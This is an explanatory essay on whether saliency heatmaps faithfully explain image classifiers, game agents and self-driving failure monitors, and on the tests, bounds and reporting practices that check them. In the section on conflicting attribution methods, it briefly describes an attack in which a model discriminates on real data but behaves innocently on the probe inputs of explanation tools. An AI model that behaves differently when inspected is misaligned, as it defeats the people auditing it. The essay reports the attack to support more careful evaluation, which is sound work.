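Radiologists can outline a tumour or an infected part of a lung, so medicine seems well suited to comparing heatmaps with expert opinion. CheXlocalize, a benchmark from 2022, allows this comparison for ten findings on chest X-rays, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Its makers trained convolutional networks to recognise the findings and explained the networks' predictions with seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. Two radiologists drew reference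 outlines on the test X-rays, and three others drew a second set to show how well experts do at the same task.

Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods but was still worse than the second group of radiologists. On average, its overlap with the reference outlines was 24% lower than theirs, and its brightest point fell inside the finding 29% less often. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76%, but for collapsed lung tissue and consolidation, the maps overlapped with the outlines better than the radiologists' drawings did. Small or irregular findings were generally the hardest, and a likely reason is that the maps are coarse. Grad-CAM's grid has 14 by 14 cells and an X-ray is about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covers roughly 140 by 140 pixels.

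The network was very good at recognising support devices such as pacemakers and tubes, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Yet the heatmap's brightest point was on the device in only 36% of cases. The map may have been wrong, or the network may have recognised these patients by something other than the device. The CheXlocalize paper points out that low overlap can't show whether the model, the map or both are at fault. High overlap doesn't prove that the model is sound either, because it measures plausibility.

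In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) ran four tests on eight attribution methods, using chest X-rays of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and pneumonia. They checked how well the maps located the disease and applied the weight test, which scrambles what the network has learned. They also compared maps from two separately trained networks of the same design (repeatability) and from two networks of different designs (reproducibility). Every method failed at least one test. The table shows location scores as areas under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better.

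| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Eight attribution methods, lowest to highest | 0.024 to 0.224 | 0.160 to 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Methods that failed the weight test | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The networks in the second row had an advantage because they learned from outlines or boxes, while the classifiers learned only from labels, so the comparison doesn't show that the maps misrepresented the classifiers. It does support Arun and colleagues' advice to use a detection or segmentation model to find disease in an image. The failures in the weight test are more worrying for anyone checking a classifier.

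Repeatability is harder to interpret because two equally accurate networks may rely on different parts of the lung, in which case faithful maps should differ. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* made the same kind of comparison for networks that diagnose glaucoma from photographs of the back of the eye. For two of the four network designs, the maps of separately trained versions generally had median correlations between 0 and 0.25. The Xception design had some of the highest correlations. The study describes it as the least sensitive to a change of model, whereas Arun and colleagues would have counted the same result in its favour.

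A heatmap can also stay the same when the model's answers get worse. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays so slightly that experts trying to identify the altered images were right less than 44.8% of the time. In a commercial prototype, such changes lowered the AUC by 8.6% without affecting the heatmap, so a doctor who used the heatmap to decide when to trust the prototype would have had no warning.

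Recent papers still offer doctors' approval of heatmaps as support for a model. For *PulmoX-Net*, a lung disease classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and rated their plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. The bright area at least partly matched the expected abnormality in 95% of the maps, but the clinicians also noticed signs of artefacts in 9%. All 100 maps came from correct predictions, so the review can't show whether a map would look suspicious when the classifier is wrong.

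*CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* is more careful. It evaluates all 47 test patients, comparing the share of the attribution inside each lesion with the lesion's share of the image, and includes deletion, insertion and weight-scrambling tests. The attribution was more concentrated on the lesion in patients whose lesions the model had outlined well (a correlation of 0.405). The paper still presents these numbers as measures of internal consistency, not as evidence that the maps identify clinically meaningful structures. The breast MRI study is a good reason for this caution, because which method ranked first there depended on what replaced the removed patches.

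Another option is to build the map into the classifier. *MedicalPatchNet* divides an X-ray into patches, scores each one separately and averages the scores:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

A map of the patch scores $s_i$ shows exactly what each patch adds to the result, because the classifier computes the result only from those scores. This also means that the classifier can't use relationships between patches. For example, radiologists judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with that of the chest, and no small patch contains both widths.

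### The COVID-19 classifiers

Early in the pandemic, many research groups reported networks that recognised COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a classifier to find out what it had learned. Like the earlier groups, they took the positive and negative images from different places. The 408 positive X-rays came from a collection of figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sets could serve as a shortcut.

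Their first evidence came from performance tests, not heatmaps. The classifier did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. A network trained on the Spanish images also did worse on images from the original sources, although its positive and negative training images came from the same region. DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations, but simpler networks lost as much performance, and so did the original design when only patients with visible signs of the disease counted as positive. These tests made shortcuts the most likely cause, but they couldn't show which ones the network had learned.

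DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients with many baselines, to make heatmaps of the features the classifier might be using. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the laterality markers, which are small letters showing the left or right side of the body. These markers looked different in the two sources. As a further check, the researchers trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the lungs, but it also frequently added or removed markers and altered the image borders.

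A bright marker on a map is weak evidence by itself, because maps in a later experiment highlighted a watermark even for networks trained without one. DeGrave and colleagues therefore swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Since

$$e^{13.85} \approx 1{,}000{,}000, \qquad e^{5.63} \approx 280$$

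the first swap multiplied the predicted odds of disease by about a million and the second divided them by about 280. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the score of the positive image as much, and only four raised that of the negative image more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an X-ray, as in many positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures come from individual examples, but they measure the effect of the suspected cue directly.

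Testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found similar differences in patient positioning between positive and negative images in both datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals, which would help a classifier wherever more men than women have the disease. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the performance. They measured the loss at new hospitals, but this conclusion is an inference because they didn't measure how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts.

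They also concluded that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in hospitals. Their study supports using heatmaps to look for shortcuts, since the maps highlighted the markers and shoulders that later tests confirmed as shortcuts. It gives much less support to approving a model because its heatmaps show no shortcuts.

Some shortcuts, such as sharpness, would be hard to find on any heatmap because they cover the whole image, like the compression traces that misled the forgery detector. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that respond to a single property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive from the negative X-rays in a dataset, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three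 collections that medical professionals had curated. However, it tests the data rather than the classifier, which may not use every shortcut the data contains.

### Claims about game-playing agents

Researchers have also used heatmaps to explain agents, which choose a series of actions instead of labelling one image. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to rewards, such as points in a video game. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how papers on such agents used heatmaps. They found 46 claims based on heatmaps in 11 papers. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims could not be tested, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

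Atrey and colleagues proposed stating each claim so that an experiment could refute it. Each claim has three parts: the objects that are bright on the map, what the agent would therefore have learned to recognise, and the behaviour this leads to. They then changed the game state itself, using versions of Atari games that let them move any object. This avoids the out-of-distribution screens that result from blurring or covering pixels.

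Their first case was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A popular claim was that agents learn to aim at tunnels, gaps in the wall that let the ball reach the upper rows. The map was bright around a tunnel. If the agent had learned about tunnels in general, the bright area should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. But it became weaker when they moved the bricks left and stronger when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern.

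The first map may still be correct. An agent may have learned to respond to a tunnel in one place but not in another, and a faithful map would then highlight the tunnel in only one of those places. The mistake was to infer a general rule about the agent from a map of one screen.

The second case was Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure. The researchers fixed the score, made it count down, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. Each change altered the agent's rewards, typically because the agent died early, so it did depend on the display. But the score's brightness on the map followed nearly the same course as in the normal game. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was only 0.04 to 0.27. The map correctly suggested that the score mattered, but it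 gave almost no information about how much changing the score would harm the agent.

In the third case, enemies near the player seemed brighter in the maps than distant ones, as one would expect if the agent had learned to avoid them. Measurements over 1,000 frames didn't support this impression. Only one of the five enemies was significantly brighter when closer (a correlation of −0.28 between brightness and distance), and another was significantly brighter when further away (0.12). When the researchers moved the enemies, all the correlations were between −0.07 and 0.04, and none was significant.

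The experiments covered two games and one kind of agent, so they can't show how often such claims are wrong. But none of the three explanations passed its test when stated the way a viewer would naturally state it. Atrey and colleagues recommend using heatmaps to explore what an agent might be doing, and experiments to test those ideas.

### An alarm for self-driving cars

Research on self-driving cars often uses heatmaps in the same way. According to the review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), attention weights are unreliable as explanations, yet the vast majority of methods that add explanations to planning and prediction rely on them. One risk-prediction study it covers included a single interesting example and no quantitative evaluation.

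A different approach is to have a program monitor the heatmaps while the car is driving and raise an alarm when they look unusual. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes a second network trained to predict the steering errors of PilotNet, which steers using camera images. The second network predicted the errors better from heatmaps than from those images. The alarm was meant to let the driver take over when the predicted error exceeded five degrees.

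*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) presents a monitor that doesn't need examples of failures. For every camera image, it uses SmoothGrad to compute a map of how sensitive the steering angle is to each pixel. It then reduces the map to one number, which can be the average brightness, the change since the previous map, or the reconstruction error of a second network trained on normal driving. ThirdEye fits a probability distribution to the numbers from normal driving and sounds an alarm when a new one is too extreme. In simulations, it predicted up to 98% of more than 350 failures caused by bad weather, poor light or deliberately damaged networks, up to three seconds ahead.

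Such a number can be useful even if the map is a poor explanation. The best version of ThirdEye in a later comparison used the change since the previous map. For maps with $N$ values, Stocco and colleagues define it by the left side of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\big(h_{t,p} - h_{t-1,p}\big) = \bar h_t - \bar h_{t-1}$$

where $h_{t,p}$ is the value of pixel $p$ at time $t$. The right side follows directly and is just the change in average brightness. Suppose the map of a lane marking, the road and a tree changes from $(0.9, 0.1, 0.2)$ to $(0.2, 0.1, 0.9)$. The bright area has jumped from the lane marking to the tree, but the average is still 0.4 and the change is zero. With this formula, the alarm would work equally well if someone shuffled the pixels of every map, which would make the maps worthless as explanations.

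An alarm only has to distinguish safe from dangerous driving. We can therefore measure its quality by counting the failures it catches and the false alarms it raises, without knowing whether the map is faithful. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) did this for ThirdEye and three alternatives. SelfOracle checks how unusual the camera image is, without using the steering network. An ensemble consists of several steering networks trained from different random starting points and sounds the alarm when they disagree. The $F_3$ score combines the first two columns and gives more weight to catching failures.

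| Monitor | Failures caught (%) | Warnings that were correct (%) | $F_3$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 88 | 24 | 66 |
| SelfOracle | 79 | 60 | 75 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94 | 78 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94 | 96 | 94 |

ThirdEye caught most failures, but about three in four of its warnings were false. It was also about 105 times slower than the ensembles because it has to compute a heatmap for every image. The result is notable because two of the three researchers had also worked on ThirdEye. It isn't directly comparable with the earlier 98%, because the researchers used 265 failures and divided the drives into time windows differently.

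The maps did contain some information that the camera images lacked. When the researchers damaged the steering network and let it drive in sunny weather, ThirdEye had an $F_3$ of 84%, against 57% for SelfOracle, which had nothing unusual to detect in the images. In extreme weather, SelfOracle did better, with 92% against ThirdEye's 66%. The ensembles of 10 and 50 networks did better than ThirdEye in both situations.

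False alarms would be a bigger problem on real roads, where failures are much rarer than in these simulations. ThirdEye's threshold was meant to allow false alarms in 5% of normal time windows. If ten in 10,000 windows came before a failure, it would catch about nine of them and raise about 500 false alarms, so under 2% of its warnings would be correct. The ensembles' threshold was meant to allow false alarms in 0.1% of normal windows, or about ten in this example, so roughly half of their warnings would be correct. These figures assume the intended rates hold on the road.

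### What a heatmap would have to establish in an assurance case

Developers of safety-critical systems often have to justify them in an assurance case, also called a safety case, which consists of a claim, evidence and an argument connecting the two. The claim might be that a classifier is safe for sorting chest X-rays in a particular hospital. The evidence could include accuracy on the hospital's own patients, and the argument would be the reasons this evidence is enough. Large claims are usually too vague to test, so developers divide them into smaller ones, for example that the classifier works equally well on X-rays from every machine in the hospital.

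Safety engineers publish reusable patterns for such arguments. Ward and Habli proposed one in 2020 for the claim that a machine-learning model is interpretable enough for its purpose. To support that claim, a developer has to justify the explanation method and how its results are presented, given the setting, when people need the explanation and who will use it. A radiologist with a minute per scan and an engineer investigating an accident may need different explanations of the same classifier.

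The evidence needed depends on the smaller claim that the heatmap supports. A claim that a monitor warns drivers in time can be judged by the monitor's record of caught failures and false alarms, and the heatmap's faithfulness doesn't matter. A claim that doctors notice more of the classifier's errors when they see its heatmaps requires a study of doctors with and without them. Deletion test scores can't replace that study, since the user studies found little connection between such scores and usefulness.

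Heatmaps must be faithful to support a claim about the model's reasons, for example that the classifier ignores laterality markers. A dark marker on a heatmap supports this claim only if the method highlights the regions the classifier uses and leaves the others dark. The developer would have to show this for the network in question, because results for one network often don't carry over to another. The developer would also have to justify generalizing from the inspected heatmaps to all the X-rays the hospital will take. Swapping the markers on a representative sample of X-rays tests the claim with fewer assumptions. The heatmaps would still belong in the developer's case as a record of the search for shortcuts, and a bright marker would be a reason to reopen the case.

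### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require heatmaps. Article 13 covers high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need certification by an outside body. Such a system must be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article doesn't specify a metric for the quality of an explanation or a minimum level of faithfulness.

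Article 14, on human oversight, adds that the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. A convincing but unfaithful heatmap could make both harder. The Act leaves it to providers, standards bodies and regulators to decide what evidence would rule this out.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Cars are mostly outside Article 13 because the EU regulates them through separate vehicle-approval rules.

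A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from medical device regulation if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so adding a heatmap doesn't free an X-ray classifier from regulation. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. In it, the agency describes visual explanations as a possible way to make a model more transparent, but warns that they can seriously mislead users unless developers design them well and validate them for their intended users. Such guidance is not binding, and the draft doesn't prescribe a particular test for heatmaps.

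## What should be checked before a heatmap is relied on?

An observation is evidence for a claim only if it is likelier when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a heatmap is bright on the lesion for 90% of classifiers that use the lesion and for 70% of classifiers that don't. Someone who starts with an even chance that a classifier uses the lesion, and then sees a bright lesion on the map, should raise that probability to only

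$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.7} \approx 0.56$$

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two rates, which is about 1.3 here. A map that left the lesion dark would be more informative, because it would lower the probability to 25%. Twelve bright maps with independent errors would raise the probability to 95%. But maps of one classifier often share their errors, because a method that outlines conspicuous objects does so on every scan. Eleven more maps may therefore add almost nothing.

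Users rarely know either rate. The checks below lower the second rate, estimate both rates, or replace the map with a test that has a better ratio.

### From the ratio to a procedure

The tester should first write down the claim to be tested. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recommends, above all, making and testing specific hypotheses that could turn out false. For example, "Replacing the lesion with healthy-looking tissue lowers the score by at least 0.2 in 80% of scans" can be tested, whereas "The classifier looks at the lungs" is too vague to be proved false. Writing the claim in advance prevents the tester from making up an explanation to suit whatever is bright. If a viewer would find any of five structures reassuring, and each is independently bright by chance on a fifth of maps, then $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, of maps will look reassuring. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*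 also recommends stating which behaviour and which inputs an explanation covers, and whether the claim is descriptive, predictive or causal.

The next check is whether the map changes with the model. Scrambling the weights catches methods that produce nearly the same map whatever the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other comparisons, such as scrambling one block of layers or using a partly trained version of the network, and notes that each tests something different. For a suspected watermark, the best comparison is a network trained on images without watermarks. This requires another training run, but it estimates the most important rate, which is how often the map marks a watermark that the network never learned to use.

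Comparing a heatmap with trivial controls shows whether it succeeds because of where objects usually are or how they look. Kuturin and colleagues argue that a map has to beat the best of these controls, not just a random map. On their edited photographs, occlusion located the edits far better than random maps did, but not as well as an edge drawing.

Repeating the test with several replacements for removed regions reveals results that come from the replacement itself. A generative model can fill a hole with natural-looking content, but Sarpong and Commey point out that the generative model then needs validating too. This option fails for forgery detectors. Kuturin and colleagues could not use a diffusion model, a common type of image generator, because it adds the same trace their detector looks for. Unnatural inputs also allow deliberate deception. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by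 Slack and colleagues in which a model discriminates on real data but behaves differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create, so both methods give innocent-looking explanations.

Trying several attribution methods can reveal that a conclusion depends on one method's assumptions. If the maps conflict, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that the methods explain the same class score for the same kind of feature, such as pixels or patches. The tester then compares the methods' baselines and ways of removing features, and reruns each method with more samples to see how much of the difference is approximation error. A conflict counts as a real disagreement only if it remains after these checks. Changing only the baseline in Integrated Gradients, from zeros to an average, can change the sign of most features' attributions.

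Reporting the uncertainty in a test result guards against drawing conclusions from too few cases. Suppose a tester trains 20 networks known to use the lesion, and the heatmap marks it in 18 of them. The estimated rate is 90%, but its 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The lower end is no higher than the rate at which the heatmap marks the lesion in networks that ignore it.

Finally, the tester changes the image and checks whether the classifier's score changes. Suppose a convincing edit that removes the lesion lowers the score for 95% of classifiers that use the lesion and 5% of those that don't. If the classifier was initially as likely as not to use the lesion, a drop in the score raises that probability from 50% to 95%. If the tester had already seen a heatmap that highlighted the lesion, and the errors of the heatmap and the edit are independent, the probability rises to 96%, so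 the heatmap has added one percentage point. Where a convincing edit is impossible, the tester can change the data instead, for example by testing the classifier on real scans from a hospital where the suspected shortcut doesn't accompany the disease.

### Querying the model many times

This last step can replace the heatmap entirely. Bilodeau and colleagues, who proved the impossibility theorems, also analysed a brute-force test for whether a score depends on a feature. The test draws $n$ random values of the feature from a range of width $\delta$, runs the model on each, and concludes that the feature matters if the score moves. It never raises a false alarm, because the score of a model that ignores the feature stays put. If the score can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, the probability of detecting an effect of size $\varepsilon$ is at least

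$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

The fraction is the share of the range covered by a bump of height $\varepsilon$ whose sides have the maximum slope, $L$. For an effect of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a range of 0.05 and $L = 1$, the fraction is 0.4, so five queries detect the effect with probability at least $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92%.

The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten watermark pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. That fits a detection chance of $0.4^{10}$ per query, or about one in 10,000. At that rate, 20 pixels would take around 200 million runs. They show that no test can do much better in the worst case, although a better-designed test might need fewer runs on models with more structure.

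A real watermark covers thousands of pixels, so nobody can test every way of changing it, but a hospital rarely needs to. Running the classifier on 300 X-rays with the watermark and again with all of it removed takes 600 model runs, while RISE takes thousands to produce a single heatmap. This test is narrower than a full search, because a classifier that doesn't react to the watermark's removal might still react to a different watermark.

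Direct querying has other limits. The formula requires a value for $L$, which is hard to establish for a deep network. If $L$ is really 10, the same five queries may detect the effect only 18% of the time. The result also depends on how the tester changes the images. Blacking out a watermark can change the score because of the black rectangle itself, as in a deletion test. But unlike a heatmap, direct querying requires the tester to choose the change openly, so a reader can judge whether it fits the claim.

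### Guarantees for small changes

Sampling can miss the one change that matters. Trying every combination of 64 image segments, each present or absent, would take more than $10^{19}$ model runs. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, replace sampling with calculated bounds. Their method, EVA, takes a set $\mathcal B$ of small changes to the pixels and works out, layer by layer, limits that the class scores cannot cross for any change in the set. From these limits it computes

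$$\overline{AO}(\mathcal B) = \max_{c' \ne c}\; \overline f_{c'}(\mathcal B) - \underline f_c(\mathcal B)$$

This is the highest score that a rival class $c'$ could reach minus the lowest score to which the predicted class $c$ could fall. If the result is negative, no change in the set can alter the prediction. The importance of a region $u$ is the amount by which this number falls when the region has to stay as it is:

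$$\mathrm{EVA}(u) = \overline{AO}(\mathcal B) - \overline{AO}(\mathcal B_u)$$

Suppose the rival's lead is $-1 + 3d_1 + d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are changes to two regions and neither can exceed 0.5 in size. The largest possible lead is $-1 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 1$. Holding the first region fixed lowers this maximum by 1.5, to −0.5, so that region's importance is 1.5. Holding the second fixed lowers it by 0.5, to 0.5, so that region's importance is 0.5. Because the maximum is negative when the first region is fixed, changes of this size to the second region alone can never alter the prediction.

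The bounds are exact in this example, but in a deep network they are usually too loose. Fel and colleagues compared four ways of calculating them on handwritten digits. For the same true value, the average bound was 4.58 with the loosest method and 1.55 with the tightest. A measure of the maps' faithfulness rose from 0.222 to 0.428 as the bounds tightened. Both terms in the EVA formula are valid upper limits, but the difference between two upper limits can be far from the true difference. EVA therefore guarantees that the calculation has covered every change in the set, but not that the importance values on the map are accurate.

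Full coverage was practical only for small networks trained on digits and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, the researchers estimated the range of activations near the end of the network by sampling and calculated bounds only for the remaining layers. They acknowledge that this gives up the theoretical guarantee. Producing 100 maps took 6,454 seconds, compared with 1,215 for RISE and 0.18 for Grad-CAM. Even a full guarantee would apply only to small changes to one image, and removing a lesion is usually a large change.

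A different kind of certificate covers the heatmap's stability. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) converts a heatmap into "important" and "not important" labels and smooths them by adding random noise to the input. It can certify that a pixel keeps its label for every input within a certain distance of the original. This protects against invisible changes to the image that would alter the map. But it doesn't show that the marked pixels matter to the classifier, since a method that marked the centre of every image would also be certified as perfectly stable.

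### Classifiers that supply their own map

Another approach is to build a classifier whose own calculation yields the map. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replace the weighted sum in each unit of a network with

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = |\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1}\; \hat w \cdot x$$

where $\hat w$ is the list of weights scaled to length 1, $\cos(x, \hat w)$ is the cosine of the angle between input and weights, and $B$ is a number above 1. Take $B = 2$ and $\hat w = (0.6, 0.8)$. The input $(3, 4)$ points in the same direction as the weights, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5. The input $(5, 0)$ is just as long, but the cosine is 0.6, and the output is $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$. A unit can respond strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights, so training pushes the weights towards patterns typical of a class.

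For any one image, the cosines are fixed numbers, and all the layers multiply together into a single matrix:

$$f(x) = W(x)\,x$$

Multiplying each pixel value by its entry in the row for a class gives contributions that add up exactly to the class score. *B-cosification* (2024) explains that the sum is exact because the units have no added constants. Ordinary ReLU networks can be rewritten in a similar way. However, *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the B-cos approach to networks that process graphs, points out that a ReLU network's weights for a given input don't generally show what the input resembles.

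Contributions that sum exactly to the output still don't predict the effect of an edit, because the matrix changes with the image. In the example above, the contributions at $(3, 4)$ are 1.8 and 3.2. If they predicted the effect of an edit, setting the first input to zero would leave an output of 3.2. Instead, the cosine falls to 0.8 and the output to 2.56. *SIC* (2025) argues that B-cos contributions satisfy the axioms proposed for Integrated Gradients, including completeness, but those axioms don't require the map to predict the effect of an edit.

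Böhle and colleagues tested the built-in maps of B-cos networks on grids of nine photographs from different classes, where a good map for one class should be bright only on that class's photograph. The maps scored close to perfect and beat every other attribution method applied to the same networks. B-cos versions of four standard networks had ImageNet accuracies between 1.9 percentage points lower and 0.6 points higher than the originals. Training and use took up to 60% longer.

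Some units also responded mainly to watermarks. The design makes this reliance on watermarks easier to see but doesn't prevent it. It also can't explain a classifier that is already installed. *B-cosification* shows how to convert an existing network by further training, instead of training a new one from scratch. But the maps then describe the converted network, and a hospital would have to repeat its tests on that network before using it.

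### A reporting checklist

Readers can't do many of these checks unless they know how a heatmap was made. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed ten items, in three groups, that a study should report.

| Group | What to report |
|---|---|
| The question | The model and the class score; what counts as a feature, and how the display treats signs, smoothing and clipping; the baseline |
| The method | How features are removed; the path or sampling plan; which axioms hold and which don't; the number of samples, random seeds and approximation error |
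| The evidence | The result of at least one scrambling test; at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability; known weaknesses that apply |

The one-paragraph example for an image classifier describes Integrated Gradients maps for the raw score of the predicted class in a ResNet-50, with a heavily blurred baseline and 200 steps along the path. It reports that the approximation error is under 1%, the maps pass the scrambling test, and the insertion score is 0.74. With these details, another researcher could recompute the maps and would know which baseline the image was compared with.

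The insertion score of 0.74 is harder to use because the example doesn't give the score of a random order or an edge drawing for comparison. None of the ten items requires a trivial control, a claim stated in advance or an experiment that tests the claim, so a study could complete the checklist and still draw an unsupported conclusion from its maps. Sarpong and Commey propose the list for authors and reviewers, not as an agreed standard.

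### If the checks can't prove a map right

A map can pass every check and still be wrong about the feature that matters. Sarpong and Commey call the scrambling tests necessary but not sufficient, and the same is true of the other checks. Controls rule out only the alternatives that the tester thought of, and several replacements can share a bias. Since editing the image provides most of the evidence, a critic can reasonably ask what the heatmap adds.

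One use of a heatmap is to choose which regions of an image to test by editing. In a made-up example, an image has 100 regions, only one of which contains a shortcut, and testing each region takes 300 edited images. Testing them all takes 30,000 model runs. If a heatmap places the right region among its top ten 80% of the time, testing only those ten takes 3,000 runs and finds the shortcut in 80% of cases, against 10% for ten regions chosen at random. A map can therefore be useful even when nine of its ten suggestions are wrong, because the edits reveal which ones are wrong and testing them wastes only some computing time.

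*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this use and does not apply its statistical requirements to exploratory work, which generates hypotheses. But the benefit depends on the kind of fault. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a thesis that includes EVA and studies with users, concludes that attribution maps are good enough to identify biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. In the example, the map also misses the shortcut a fifth of the time, so ten negative tests would not rule it out.

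Testing several regions chosen from a heatmap raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. A threshold of 0.5% for each region brings it back to about 5%. The tester should also edit new images, because a region that stood out by chance in the first set may look important again if it is tested on the same images.
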